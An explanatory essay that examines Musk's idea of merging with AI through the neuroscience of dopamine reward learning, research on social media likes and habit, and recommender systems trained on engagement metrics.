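# Engagement-optimized AI and human reward: who trains whom, and what it means for merging with AI

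## The argument that AI could serve human drives as the cortex does

Merging with artificial intelligence (AI) means joining a human mind and a machine so closely, through a brain implant or constant use, that the two act as one agent. Nobody has done this. The best-known advocate is Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants. He presents merging partly as an answer to superintelligence, meaning AI that can outthink people in every way. The idea is that if people cannot control such a system from outside, they might be able to become part of it.

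Whether human drives would be in charge after a merger with AI depends on which side shapes the other. Human brains and many AI systems both learn from reward, though the word means something different for each. Some popular social media feeds, companion apps and chatbots combine the two kinds of learning. Companies tune these products to measures of use, and what they show can reward the user. These products are the closest thing to evidence about merging so far.

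### Musk's third layer

Musk made his case in two conversations with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In the first, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* (2019), he compared the human brain to a monkey brain with a computer attached. The monkey brain is the limbic system, a group of structures deep in the brain that he treats as the source of hunger, anger and lust. The computer is the cortex, the folded outer sheet that does much of the reasoning and planning. Musk argued that "the dumb thing controls the smart thing" and gave sex as his evidence. People put a stupendous amount of thought into having sex with no intention of having children, he said, because it makes the limbic system happy.

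He then added a "tertiary layer" of digital superintelligence on top. He said that the cortex is vastly more intelligent than the limbic system, yet the two work well together, and he has never met anyone who wanted to delete either. So perhaps something vastly more intelligent than the cortex could coexist with both.

By the second conversation, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), the third layer had become the phone or laptop that people already own. On this view, dating apps apply computing power to the same old drive. Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, and Musk suggested that humans might be a "source of will". If wants start in the limbic system and pass through the cortex to the computer, a benign AI might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy".

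Musk never lays this out as a formal argument. Put in order, the two conversations give something like this:

1. The limbic system supplies a person's wants, and the cortex, though far more intelligent, works mainly to satisfy them.
2. The arrangement works well and people like it, so a large gap in intelligence does not by itself stop the simpler party from directing the cleverer one.
3. Phones and computers already form a third layer that works for the same wants, and a superintelligent AI could take that position.
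4. When brain and machine connect, the machine will do most of the adapting, because it is far more malleable.
5. Something has to supply a purpose, and human drives can do that.
6. Therefore a superintelligent AI, joined closely enough to people, might serve human drives as the cortex does.

Musk himself said "might", so it would be unfair to treat the argument as a confident forecast. In 2019 he put the chance that Neuralink would let people merge with improving AI at "above zero percent", and said that if you can't beat them you should join them.

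The fourth premise is only about decoding signals, and it leaves open whether a person's habits and wants would change over years of use. Fridman had asked how an implant and a brain could find a common code, and Musk answered that the software must adapt to the brain, since neurons have little room to adapt to electrodes. Musk did allow for some adjustment in the brain, because the kind of implant he has in mind would have write access, the ability to stimulate neurons as well as record from them.

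Speed, his main reason for wanting an implant, doesn't settle the matter either. He estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, and that for an AI working at terabits per second this would be "like talking to a tree". A faster link would presumably help people tell a machine what they want, but it would also carry more of what the machine sends back.

Fridman objected in 2024 that human will seems to be more than limbic. He said that people want power, that they sometimes want to relieve suffering, and that groups have more complex motives than their members do. Musk replied that power is limbic too and that not everybody wants to relieve suffering, but he granted that some goals, such as his own interest in the nature of the universe, are "fairly cerebral". If some purposes arise in the cortex, the cortex does more than serve the limbic system,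 and an AI that pleased only the limbic system would leave those purposes out, even if pleasing a drive counts as serving it.

### What keeps the cortex in service

Musk says that the limbic system doesn't understand what the cortex is doing, but his premises don't explain how it keeps the cortex on task. The most promising answer is that the limbic system, though simpler, controls what the cortex learns from.

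An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a theory of this kind by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and produces almost nothing useful at birth, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolution has largely hardwired. The steering subsystem sends signals that act as rewards and corrections. The learning subsystems of squirrels and humans have much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other because these signals differ.

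A hardwired circuit can respond to sugar or warmth, but it has no representation of a colleague or a debt, though people find such things highly motivating. To explain this, Byrnes proposes go-between circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one sits in the learning part of the brain and learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering part, such as tears or goosebumps. Inputs that help the prediction stay connected, and useless ones fade. Eventually a learned idea ("I have just made a fool of myself in front of someone I admire") can set off an innate reaction, which then acts as a training signal itself. On this account, the Thought Assessors and the steering circuits that use them keep a growing set of learned motives in line with instinct.

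The Asterisk essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details". It cites some support, such as a 2023 finding that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a teacher with a lot of built-in knowledge would need them. The review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* describes a proposal by other researchers that the pupil can also become a teacher, because learning driven by dopamine shapes the prefrontal cortex, the part behind the forehead, into a second learning system with its own method.

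If Byrnes is even roughly right, Musk's second premise depends on an unstated condition. The simpler party can direct the cleverer one as long as it supplies the rewards the cleverer one learns from. A superintelligent third layer would meet that condition only if its training signal really came from human drives.

"Limbic system" is a loose label, and the usual picture of brain layers that accompanies it is wrong. Rajmohan and Mohandas (2007), in *The limbic system*, trace the word to Paul Broca, who in 1878 described a "limbic" lobe at the border of the cortex, and the full term to Paul MacLean in 1952. MacLean later popularized the "triune brain": a reptilian core, an emotional layer from early mammals and a thinking layer on top. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), report that neurobiologists have long since discredited the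 idea that evolution added newer structures over older ones. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022), in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, add that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions in different proportions, that emotion and thought draw on overlapping networks, and that the hippocampus, officially "limbic", mostly deals with memory. A fixed chain of command is also doubtful, since *Refocusing neuroscience* describes the brain as "heterarchical", or without fixed hierarchies. This leaves a more modest version of Musk's first premise, in which some largely innate circuits supply signals from which the rest of the brain learns.

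### Reward as a teaching signal

The best-studied of those signals runs through the reward circuitry, which consists of dopamine neurons in the midbrain and the regions they connect to. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) describes how it seems to work. An unexpected reward makes the neurons fire in a burst, which releases dopamine into the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. The dopamine strengthens certain connections that were active just before the reward came, so the animal is more likely to do the same thing the next time it meets the same situation. This process is called reinforcement.

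Researchers can reinforce behavior without any natural reward. After they made dopamine neurons in mice sensitive to light, the mice would poke their noses into a hole or press a lever just to have light activate those neurons. Some kept pressing even when each press also shocked their feet.

Reward teaches only so far as it is a surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount the experiment that made this plain. The psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, although it came just as close in time to the outcome, because the first had already told them everything. What drives learning is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In its usual modern form:

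δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here, s is the animal's current situation and s′ is the next one. The value V(s) is the total reward the animal expects from s onward, with later rewards counting for less. V(s′) is the value of the next situation, and r is the reward that arrives between the two. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much future rewards count. The prediction error is δ (delta). The animal then updates V(s) by adding δ multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate.

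Suppose a monkey has learned that a tone comes before a squirt of juice. The tone has a value of 8, no further reward follows the juice, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the juice is worth 10, the prediction error is δ = 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 8 = 2, and the value of the tone rises to 8.2. If the juice is worth exactly 8, the error is zero and the monkey learns nothing. If no juice comes, δ is −8 and the value drops to 7.2. Before the tone, the monkey expects nothing. When the tone sounds, no juice has arrived yet, but δ = 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 0 = 7.2, so the tone alone now produces most of the teaching signal that the juice used to produce.

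Dopamine neurons behave much like this. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired more for an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. These neurons did not react to a fully expected reward, and their firing fell below its normal rate when an expected reward failed to come. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024), an early reward excites the neurons, while a late one causes a dip in firing at the expected moment and a burst when it arrives.

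In a recent preprint, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) had mice smell one of two odours on each trial. Three times in four, one of the odours was followed by a pulse of light that released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum. No food or water came with the light. With training, the mice's dopamine neurons began to respond to that odour, and their activity dipped when the light failed to follow, as the formula requires. The effects were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water, and they come from five animals. When the team instead stimulated striatal neurons directly in different patterns, the dopamine neurons responded to changes in the stimulation much as the formula predicts, which suggests that the subtraction is built into the circuit.

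The formula doesn't account for everything dopamine does. Dudhabhate and Costa list findings that fit it badly. Dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and it plays a part in learning even when there is no reward. They think the field may soon heavily revise the theory or drop it. Musk's argument needs only the weaker claim that a burst of dopamine can reinforce whatever came before it, and that claim looks much safer.

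### Wanting without liking

Musk speaks of making the limbic system "happy", a word that covers two things the brain handles separately. Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine caused pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge was one of them, as he recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), but his experiments with rats changed his mind.

Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so experimenters can use these reactions to measure pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum. They never ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when someone put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for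 food, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more. Berridge named the motivation to pursue a reward "wanting" and the pleasure it gives "liking". On his account, dopamine drives wanting but isn't needed for liking.

People show the same split between wanting and liking. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give normal pleasure ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they have become apathetic about getting them. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported that both were worthless and insisted that they were sampling the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

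So wanting can steer behaviour without any pleasure, and sometimes without the person noticing. This is a problem for a machine that learns from human behaviour, because pressing, returning and staying are fairly good evidence of wanting but much poorer evidence of liking. A system could get very good at making people want to use it while they enjoy themselves no more than before, and the behavioural record might not show this.

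### Machines that learn from a score

Computer scientists borrowed the idea of reinforcement from animal psychology. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned the prediction error into a learning procedure for machines, and later programmers used it to train programs that played backgammon and chess at master level, as Dudhabhate and Costa recount. A reinforcement-learning program tries an action, receives a score from a rule called the reward function, and adjusts its internal numbers so that high-scoring actions become more likely.

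An animal gets its rewards from circuits it was born with, but a program's rewards have to be defined by someone. In a game this is easy, because a win can score one and a loss zero. For a consumer product, designers need something they can measure across millions of people, so they often use an engagement metric such as clicks, watch time, conversation length or return visits. Some products don't, strictly speaking, learn by trial and error. They predict the metric and show whatever has the highest prediction, but the choice of metric still determines what they get better at.

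Suppose an app sends one of two reminders each evening and scores one point if the person opens it within the hour. Each reminder starts with an estimated score of 0.30. The app sends the second reminder, the person opens the app, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for that reminder rises to 0.30 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.37. The app will now send that reminder more often. The person may also have found something better than expected in the app. If so, their brain has raised the value of the reminder by much the same arithmetic, and the same event has trained both the app and the person, although only the company chose what scores a point.

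Musk's picture includes human drives and a machine, but leaves out the company. In a commercial product, the company writes the reward function and has its own reasons for choosing it.

### Which way the training runs

By direction of training I-O diagrams would show arrows both ways, which is exactly the difficulty.

An input-output diagram of the reminder app, for instance, has one arrow from the person's taps to the program and another from the reminders to the person. Who trains whom depends on whose signals change the other's lasting behaviour, and on who sets the goal those signals serve.

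Musk hopes that human drives will set the goal and human signals will train the machine, with nearly all the lasting change happening in the machine. Training can also run in the opposite direction, where a company sets the goal and the machine's outputs change the person by reinforcing whatever behaviour raises the company's metric. The person may only act differently, for example by checking a phone more often, or may undergo a preference shift, which is a lasting change in what they want. A preference shift is much harder to show, because people can act differently for months while wanting what they always wanted.

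Both directions can operate in the same product at the same time, so it isn't enough to find one of them and stop looking. Four questions help to separate them in any particular case:

1. Who chose the number being maximized? It could be the user, the company, a researcher or nobody in particular.
2. Which human signal trains the machine? A click, a rating and a long conversation carry different information, and some track wanting far better than liking.
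3. Which machine output rewards the human? Without one, the machine may inform or annoy people but it does not reinforce anything they do.
4. What changes lastingly on each side? For the machine, this means its stored numbers. For the person it means habits or wants that persist once the output stops.

Natural selection set the brain's goal through innate circuits. Dopamine and other signals from those circuits train the cortex and striatum, whose plans obtain the food, warmth and company that count as rewards. Most of the lasting change happens in the cortex and striatum, while the hypothalamus and brainstem change little. Musk would like AI to extend this pattern as a third layer.

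Addiction is the exception. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated, intermittent use of a drug can leave a vulnerable person's dopamine system more reactive to drug cues for months or years, so that wanting the drug increases while liking it stays level or falls. In such a person, the cortex has guided behavior toward a drug that altered the circuit the cortex learns from. This doesn't happen to everyone who takes drugs. By their figures, 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

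## Likes and notifications as rewards for posting and checking

A person who posts a photo and gets a lot of likes may learn to post more, even if no machine learns anything from it. Likes are a good place to start because a like counter only adds up the likes and shows the total, so researchers can study the human learner more or less alone. The reward is approval from other users, but the company decides to count likes, display the count and send notifications about it.

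Popular accounts of social media and dopamine often treat three claims as one: that the feed activates the brain's reward circuitry, that it reinforces behaviour, and that it lastingly alters the circuitry. Each claim needs its own evidence. Food, for example, activates a hungry person's reward circuitry without damaging it. Learning any habit changes some connections in the brain, so the third claim has to mean more than that. It might mean that the circuitry has become less reactive to rewards and their cues, or more reactive, as Robinson and Berridge argue happens with addictive drugs.

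### Posting sooner when likes come faster

The most direct test of reinforcement comes from Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*. They analysed over one million posts by about 4,000 people. The largest of their four data sets covered 851,946 posts by 2,039 Instagram users who had taken part in a photography contest in 2014. The other three together covered 190,721 picture posts by 2,127 people on discussion forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The team added the forums partly because some people use Instagram to make money and some Instagram likes are fake.

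The researchers treated each user like an animal in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that delivers food. An animal that can press whenever it wants tends to press faster when food comes at a higher rate, because it misses more food during each pause. If likes work the same way, people should wait less time between posts when likes have been coming in faster.

In the team's model, a person balances two costs. Posting again soon takes effort, since they have to take and upload another picture, but waiting means missing the likes that another post would have brought. After each post the model computes a version of the reward prediction error:

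δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

Here, R is the number of likes the post gets, and τ (tau) is the gap between posts. C is how much effort posting takes for this person, and R̄ (R-bar) is the net reward per unit of time the person has come to expect. The effort term C/τ is large when the gap is short, and the waiting term R̄τ is large when the gap is long. A positive δ raises R̄ and a negative one lowers it. The model also compares each gap with the one before. After a longer wait than last time, the next gap tends to be shorter if the result was disappointing and longer if it was better than expected.

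Suppose a person always waits τ days between posts, gets R likes for each post, and spends C/τ in effort on it. Their net reward per day is (R − C/τ)/τ. If R and C are both 10, posting daily gives (10 − 10)/1 = 0, posting every two days gives (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5, and posting every four days gives (10 − 2.5)/4, or about 1.9. The best gap is two days. If the likes double to 20 per post, posting every two days gives (20 − 5)/2 = 7.5, but posting daily gives (20 − 10)/1 = 10. For an ideal reward-seeker, doubling the likes therefore halves the best gap from two days to one.

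Real people seem to adjust less. On Instagram, Lindström and colleagues found that each 1% rise in a user's estimated R̄ was associated with a gap about 0.34% shorter. On the forums, the equivalent figures ranged from 0.18% to 0.41%. In the example, R̄ rises fourfold, from 2.5 to 10. If the Instagram figure held for each further 1% of that rise, the 48-hour gap would shrink to about 30 hours. This is only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates a long way.

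In the simplest alternative model, each person has a typical gap between posts, and likes don't affect it. The reward model fit the data better than this one for about 70% of the Instagram users and on all three forums. It also did better than versions without the effort term or the average reward rate, versions in which effort stayed fixed or grew with waiting, and a model based on how animals forage. Gaps were 18% shorter on Instagram, or about eight hours, when the estimated reward rate was high rather than low, and between 8 and 18% shorter on the forums. When the team sorted users into four groups by their learning rate, effort term and starting gap, though, one group barely reacted to likes.

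Something else could drive both likes and posting. A gardener having a good summer, for example, might take more pictures and also get more likes for them. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people recruited online could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes supposedly came from other participants, but the researchers drew the numbers at random, from 0 to 9 per post in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other. Some people got the higher rate first and others second. People waited 10.9% longer between posts at the lower rate, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only a little over 1% of the time.

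So likes can reinforce posting, but people posted only slightly faster when the average number of likes rose from 4.5 to 14.5. A 25-minute session can't show whether the effect lasts. Participants with more Instagram followers reacted less to the added likes. The Instagram data likewise suggested that people with many followers got less value from each like, perhaps because they had become used to getting them.

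The model covers when people post but not what they post. Learning theory may explain content less well. Lindström and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people whose posts received negative ratings went on to write worse ones, although the theory would predict better ones.

### Unpredictable rewards for checking

Checking a phone and posting are rewarded by different rules, which psychologists call schedules. On a ratio schedule, rewards depend on the number of actions, as with a slot machine. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed and the next action collects it, so acting faster doesn't produce more rewards. Either kind is "variable" if the required number of actions or length of time changes unpredictably.

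Other people decide when to give likes, so checking for likes is closest to a variable interval schedule. Someone who checks ten times as often finds out about their likes sooner but doesn't get more of them. The usual comparison with a slot machine fits pull-to-refresh better, where the user drags the screen down and lets go to reload the feed. If the app has plenty of posts to show, each pull can bring up something new, and the user can't know beforehand whether it will be good.

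A notification works more like the tone before the juice in the monkey example. It signals that a reward is waiting, and it surprises the user because it comes at no fixed time. With notifications off, the user has to check without knowing whether a reward is there.

The prediction error formula suggests why unpredictable rewards might matter. Suppose half of all checks turn up something worth 10 and the rest turn up nothing. The person comes to expect 5, so each check gives an error of +5 or −5, and the errors never shrink toward zero as they would with a reliable reward. Checking is still worth no more than a guaranteed 5, but the habit may be harder to unlearn, because someone used to finding nothing half the time needs a long run of blank checks to notice that the rewards have stopped.

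Maza, Fox and colleagues (2023) state in the introduction to *Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media* that likes, notifications and messages arrive on a "maximally powerful variable reinforcement schedule", but they didn't test this. The meme experiment didn't test it either, because the average number of likes changed between its two halves while their unpredictability stayed about the same. It is plausible that unpredictability adds to the appeal of checking, but the experiment shows only that the amount of reward matters.

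Whether companies intended likes and notifications to work as rewards is a separate question. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) describes online environments as designed mainly to serve commercial interests, partly by capturing and holding attention. In March 2026, Meta and Google lost a case, K.G.M. v. Meta et al., over whether they had deliberately designed addictive platforms, according to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). That finding concerned the design of whole platforms, and it does not prove that the designer of pull-to-refresh had a reward schedule in mind.

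### Habit, self-control and addiction

If rewards have built a habit, some of it should remain after conditions change. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. The participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

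The researchers offered a random group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. If money had been the only reason for the drop, the difference should have disappeared when the payments ended. Using the apps less for a while apparently made people want to use them less later, or at least weakened the habit.

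To test self-control, a second randomized treatment let people set daily time limits that took effect the next day and that they mostly couldn't override on the spot. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use, and average use across the group fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. They would have little reason to pay for these limits if they expected to follow their own plans without them.

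Allcott and colleagues count a product as addictive when using it now makes people use it more later and they also use it more than they would have chosen in advance. They fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that without self-control problems people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31%. This estimate is larger than the direct effect of the limits because it includes the habit that builds up from overuse, and it depends on assumptions about how that habit fades. The effect varied widely between participants. In their 2026 brief, they put the contribution of self-control problems at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

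A machine scored on time spent would get as much credit for those 48 minutes as for the time people had planned to spend.

The experiment is limited evidence about likes because it changed total use, so the habit might come from news, messages from friends or having something to do in a queue. The participants also chose to join, and they took part early in the pandemic, before short video had spread to so many apps. Allcott and colleagues point out that a habit can reflect learning that benefits the user. Cutting use slightly improved an overall measure of well-being, mainly through better concentration, but happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

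Many users go further and call themselves addicted. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 American adults in two studies, the first with 380 Instagram users roughly representative of the country's users. They asked people whether they felt addicted and assessed them on six clinical symptoms, including urges to use the app and failed attempts to cut down. About 18% said they were addicted, but only 2% met the criteria for being at risk, according to Net Influencer's *Most Instagram Users Overestimate Their Addiction to Social Media, Study Finds*. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson adds that the share who are actually addicted is probably even smaller, since a professional would be unlikely to diagnose everyone in the at-risk group. He thinks most people would feel more in control if they thought of their use as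 a habit.

This seems at odds with the survey in *Digital Addiction*, where 41% of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of more severe addiction. But having one symptom is much more common than having several together, and a person can have a real habit they wish were weaker without having a disorder. The DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, but not social media addiction.

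### Likes and short videos in the brain scanner

Most brain studies of social media rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different regions. fMRI doesn't measure dopamine. A stronger signal in the striatum is consistent with a dopamine response, but other kinds of activity can also produce it.

Studies fairly consistently link likes to activity in the brain's reward regions. A 2025 review, *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain*, describes two fMRI studies by Sherman and colleagues in which adolescents and young adults used a simulated social media feed. Both giving and receiving likes were associated with activity in regions including the nucleus accumbens. An older review, *Social Media Usage and Development of Psychiatric Disorders in Childhood and Adolescence*, reports that Meshi and colleagues found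 a link between people's engagement with social media and how strongly their ventral (lower) striatum responded to feedback about their reputation.

Earlier brain-imaging studies that Lindström and colleagues cite found that social rewards and money rely on closely overlapping mechanisms. The scans support the view that a like is a reward, but they can't show that it is an especially powerful one or that it will bring people back to the app later.

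The evidence that personalized short videos engage the brain's reward circuitry is weaker. A 2023 review, *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*, covers an experiment by Su and colleagues on 30 TikTok users with an average age of about 24. In the scanner, each person watched unfamiliar videos, some that TikTok had recommended to their own account and others that it recommends to new users. The personalized videos produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a set of regions that tends to be active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander. They also strengthened the connections between parts of that network and visual and auditory areas. These results suggest that personalization made a difference, but the default mode network isn't the reward circuitry. A second paper on connections between brain networks used the same 30 people,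 so it isn't an independent replication.

Another experiment comes a little closer to reward. *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior* (2022) mainly studied how these two regions work together in animals stimulating their own brains, and how they influence dopamine neurons. In a further experiment, people watched TikTok clips that the app's algorithm had picked for them, as well as clips put together at random. Compared with rest, the recommended clips activated both regions, along with many others. That comparison doesn't isolate what the algorithm added, because watching almost any video differs from lying in a scanner with nothing to watch.

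### Whether heavy use changes the circuitry

*Striatal dopamine synthesis capacity reflects smartphone social activity* (Westbrook, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) is the only study here that measured dopamine chemistry. The researchers used positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer through the body, to estimate how readily the striatum makes dopamine in each of 22 healthy adults. Software then logged every touch of the participants' phones for about a month.

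People who made a larger share of their touches in social apps had a lower capacity to make dopamine in the putamen, a part of the striatum involved in movement and habit. The number of touches a day had no reliable link with this capacity. Speed, daily touches and share of social touches together accounted for 55% of the differences between people. To check that the link was specific to social apps, the team shuffled the labels "social" and "non-social" 1,000 times. The real labels gave a stronger relationship than nearly all the shuffled ones.

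The study can't show that social apps use up dopamine. Each person had only one scan, so people whose brains make less dopamine may prefer social apps to begin with. The "social" category also included chat and messaging apps, so much of the activity may have had nothing to do with likes. The researchers had not predicted that the link would appear in the putamen, and they call for replication in larger samples. They also note that other studies have found higher dopamine synthesis in people with gambling addiction.

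Strong correlations in small PET samples have a poor record, which is another reason for caution. Earlier small studies had linked striatal dopamine synthesis capacity to working memory and impulsivity, with correlations of 0.6 or higher. A 2023 PET study, *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity*, failed to reproduce those correlations in a much larger sample. It didn't look at phone use, so it doesn't refute Westbrook's team.

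Maza and colleagues looked for change over time, which is better evidence than a single scan. They followed 169 students from three middle schools in rural North Carolina, starting at about age 12 or 13. The students first reported how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. They then had up to three yearly fMRI scans while playing a simple game, in which a cue showed whether pressing a button fast enough would earn them a smiling face or spare them an angry one.

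At age 12, the 56 students who checked more than 15 times a day had weaker responses to the cue than the 79 who checked each of the apps less than once a day. The difference appeared in the amygdala, insula, ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex. Over the next two years, the frequent checkers' responses grew stronger and the others' grew weaker.

This is probably the best evidence for lasting change, but it is still weak. The groups already differed at the first scan, and nobody assigned students to check more or less, so family life, friendships or the timing of puberty could explain both the checking and the brain responses. The pattern was also the same whether students were hoping for a smile or trying to avoid a frown, which suggests a growing sensitivity to what other people think in general, not just a growing appetite for reward. The Winston Center's *The brains of teens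 who frequently check social media become increasingly sensitive*, a summary from the researchers' university, says the change could lead to compulsive checking or help teenagers cope with a social life that is increasingly online.

Asking about checking only once may be less of a weakness than it seems. In a separate study of 189 people aged 10 to 25, *Longitudinal associations between social media use, mental well-being and structural brain development*, each person's time on social media stayed fairly stable across three yearly assessments. But time spent isn't the same as the number of checks.

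In the preprint *Social media and smartphone use are associated with blunted striatal reward response*, 29 adolescents aged 13 to 15 played a gambling game in a scanner. Those who used social media more had weaker striatal responses to prediction errors, and TikTok use accounted for most of the link. In another study, by contrast, frequent checkers' responses to social cues rose over time. The tasks are too different for these results to contradict each other, but people could cite them selectively to claim that phones either dull the reward system or make it more reactive.

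Several studies also link heavy use to less grey matter in parts of the striatum, but having less grey matter there might make someone more prone to heavy use. The 2026 review *Navigating the Algorithm* reports that other work on screen use and brain development found no effect on functional organization, and that researchers have yet to establish what causes what. To find out whether social media alters the circuitry, researchers would need to change people's use at random, as Allcott and colleagues did, and also scan their brains before and after.

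## Recommender systems trained on clicks and watch time

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees next. Unlike a like counter, which only adds up what people do, it also learns from their behavior. The system and its users can therefore train each other, as with the reminder app.

### How a click changes the next ranking

A typical feed runs in a loop. The app logs what it showed a person and how they responded, for example by clicking, replying, scrolling past or watching for 40 seconds. Engineers use these logs to train a model that predicts how likely a given person is to do each of these things with a given post. When the person next opens the app, a fast filter first narrows a huge stock of posts to a manageable number, and the model makes its predictions for each one. For each post, the system multiplies every prediction by a weight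 and adds up the results, then puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. The app logs how the person responds to these posts too, and engineers train later versions of the model on those logs.

The company's goals enter mainly through the weights. Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in 2023. A like was worth 0.5 points, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. Suppose the model predicts that a person has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking an insulting political post and a 2% chance of replying to it. Counting only those two actions, the garden photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5, or about 0.12, and the political post scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.29. The feed ranks the political post first, although the person is less than half as likely to like it.

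Companies could ask people what they want to see, but according to Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, developers have largely abandoned systems that use people's ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict behaviour, but if the aim is to find out what people want, it assumes that their behaviour shows what they want. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal result that nobody can work out both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behaviour alone. For example, the log of someone watching videos for an hour looks the same whether they wanted to watch for an hour or wanted to watch for ten minutes and found it hard to stop.

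### Credit for what people do later

A ranker like this scores a post by what the person will probably do with that post. The score doesn't include whether the post keeps them in the app afterwards or brings them back the next day. Reinforcement learning can take these later effects into account.

Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, describe one way to do it. Several of the team worked at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Their reward is a weighted sum of measures such as clicks, how far the person scrolls, and how soon they return. The return measure is a constant divided by the time between two visits, so coming back after 6 hours earns four times as much as coming back after 24. For each item it could show, the program estimates the total reward that would follow:

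Q = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the item itself, r₁ is the reward from the next one, and so on. γ is the discount factor, as in the dopamine formula, and the program corrects its estimates of Q using a prediction error of the same form.

Suppose video A has a 30% chance of a click, after which the person usually leaves. Video B has a 20% chance, but the person then stays for three more videos with a 20% chance each. A one-step ranker picks A, while a program that also counts later clicks picks B. If a click is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, A's total is 0.3 and B's is 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 0.69.

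Zou and colleagues trained their recommender on old logs and a simulation of user behaviour, because an untrained one would annoy customers if it practised on them. They report that it beat existing methods on synthetic data and on a real e-commerce data set.

A return visit is hard to credit to any one video when the person has watched sixty. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, get round this with a reward model, a trained program that supplies the score in place of a fixed formula. Several of them worked at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, and they say that they want people to consume more items per visit and to visit more often. A "teacher", who can be a person or a simple program, compares two histories of use. If one user goes from opening the app rarely to opening it often while another drifts away, the teacher prefers the history of growing use. The reward model assigns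 points to each step in both histories. If the totals are A and B, the model's predicted chance that the teacher prefers the history with total A is

P = eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

With totals of 3 and 2, that chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the points until the predictions match the teacher's choices. The points then become the recommender's reward.

The "human preferences" in the method's full name are the teacher's preferences about how much somebody else uses an app. Xue and colleagues treat growing use as a sign of satisfaction, which it often may be, but it can also come from the self-control problems that Allcott and colleagues measured.

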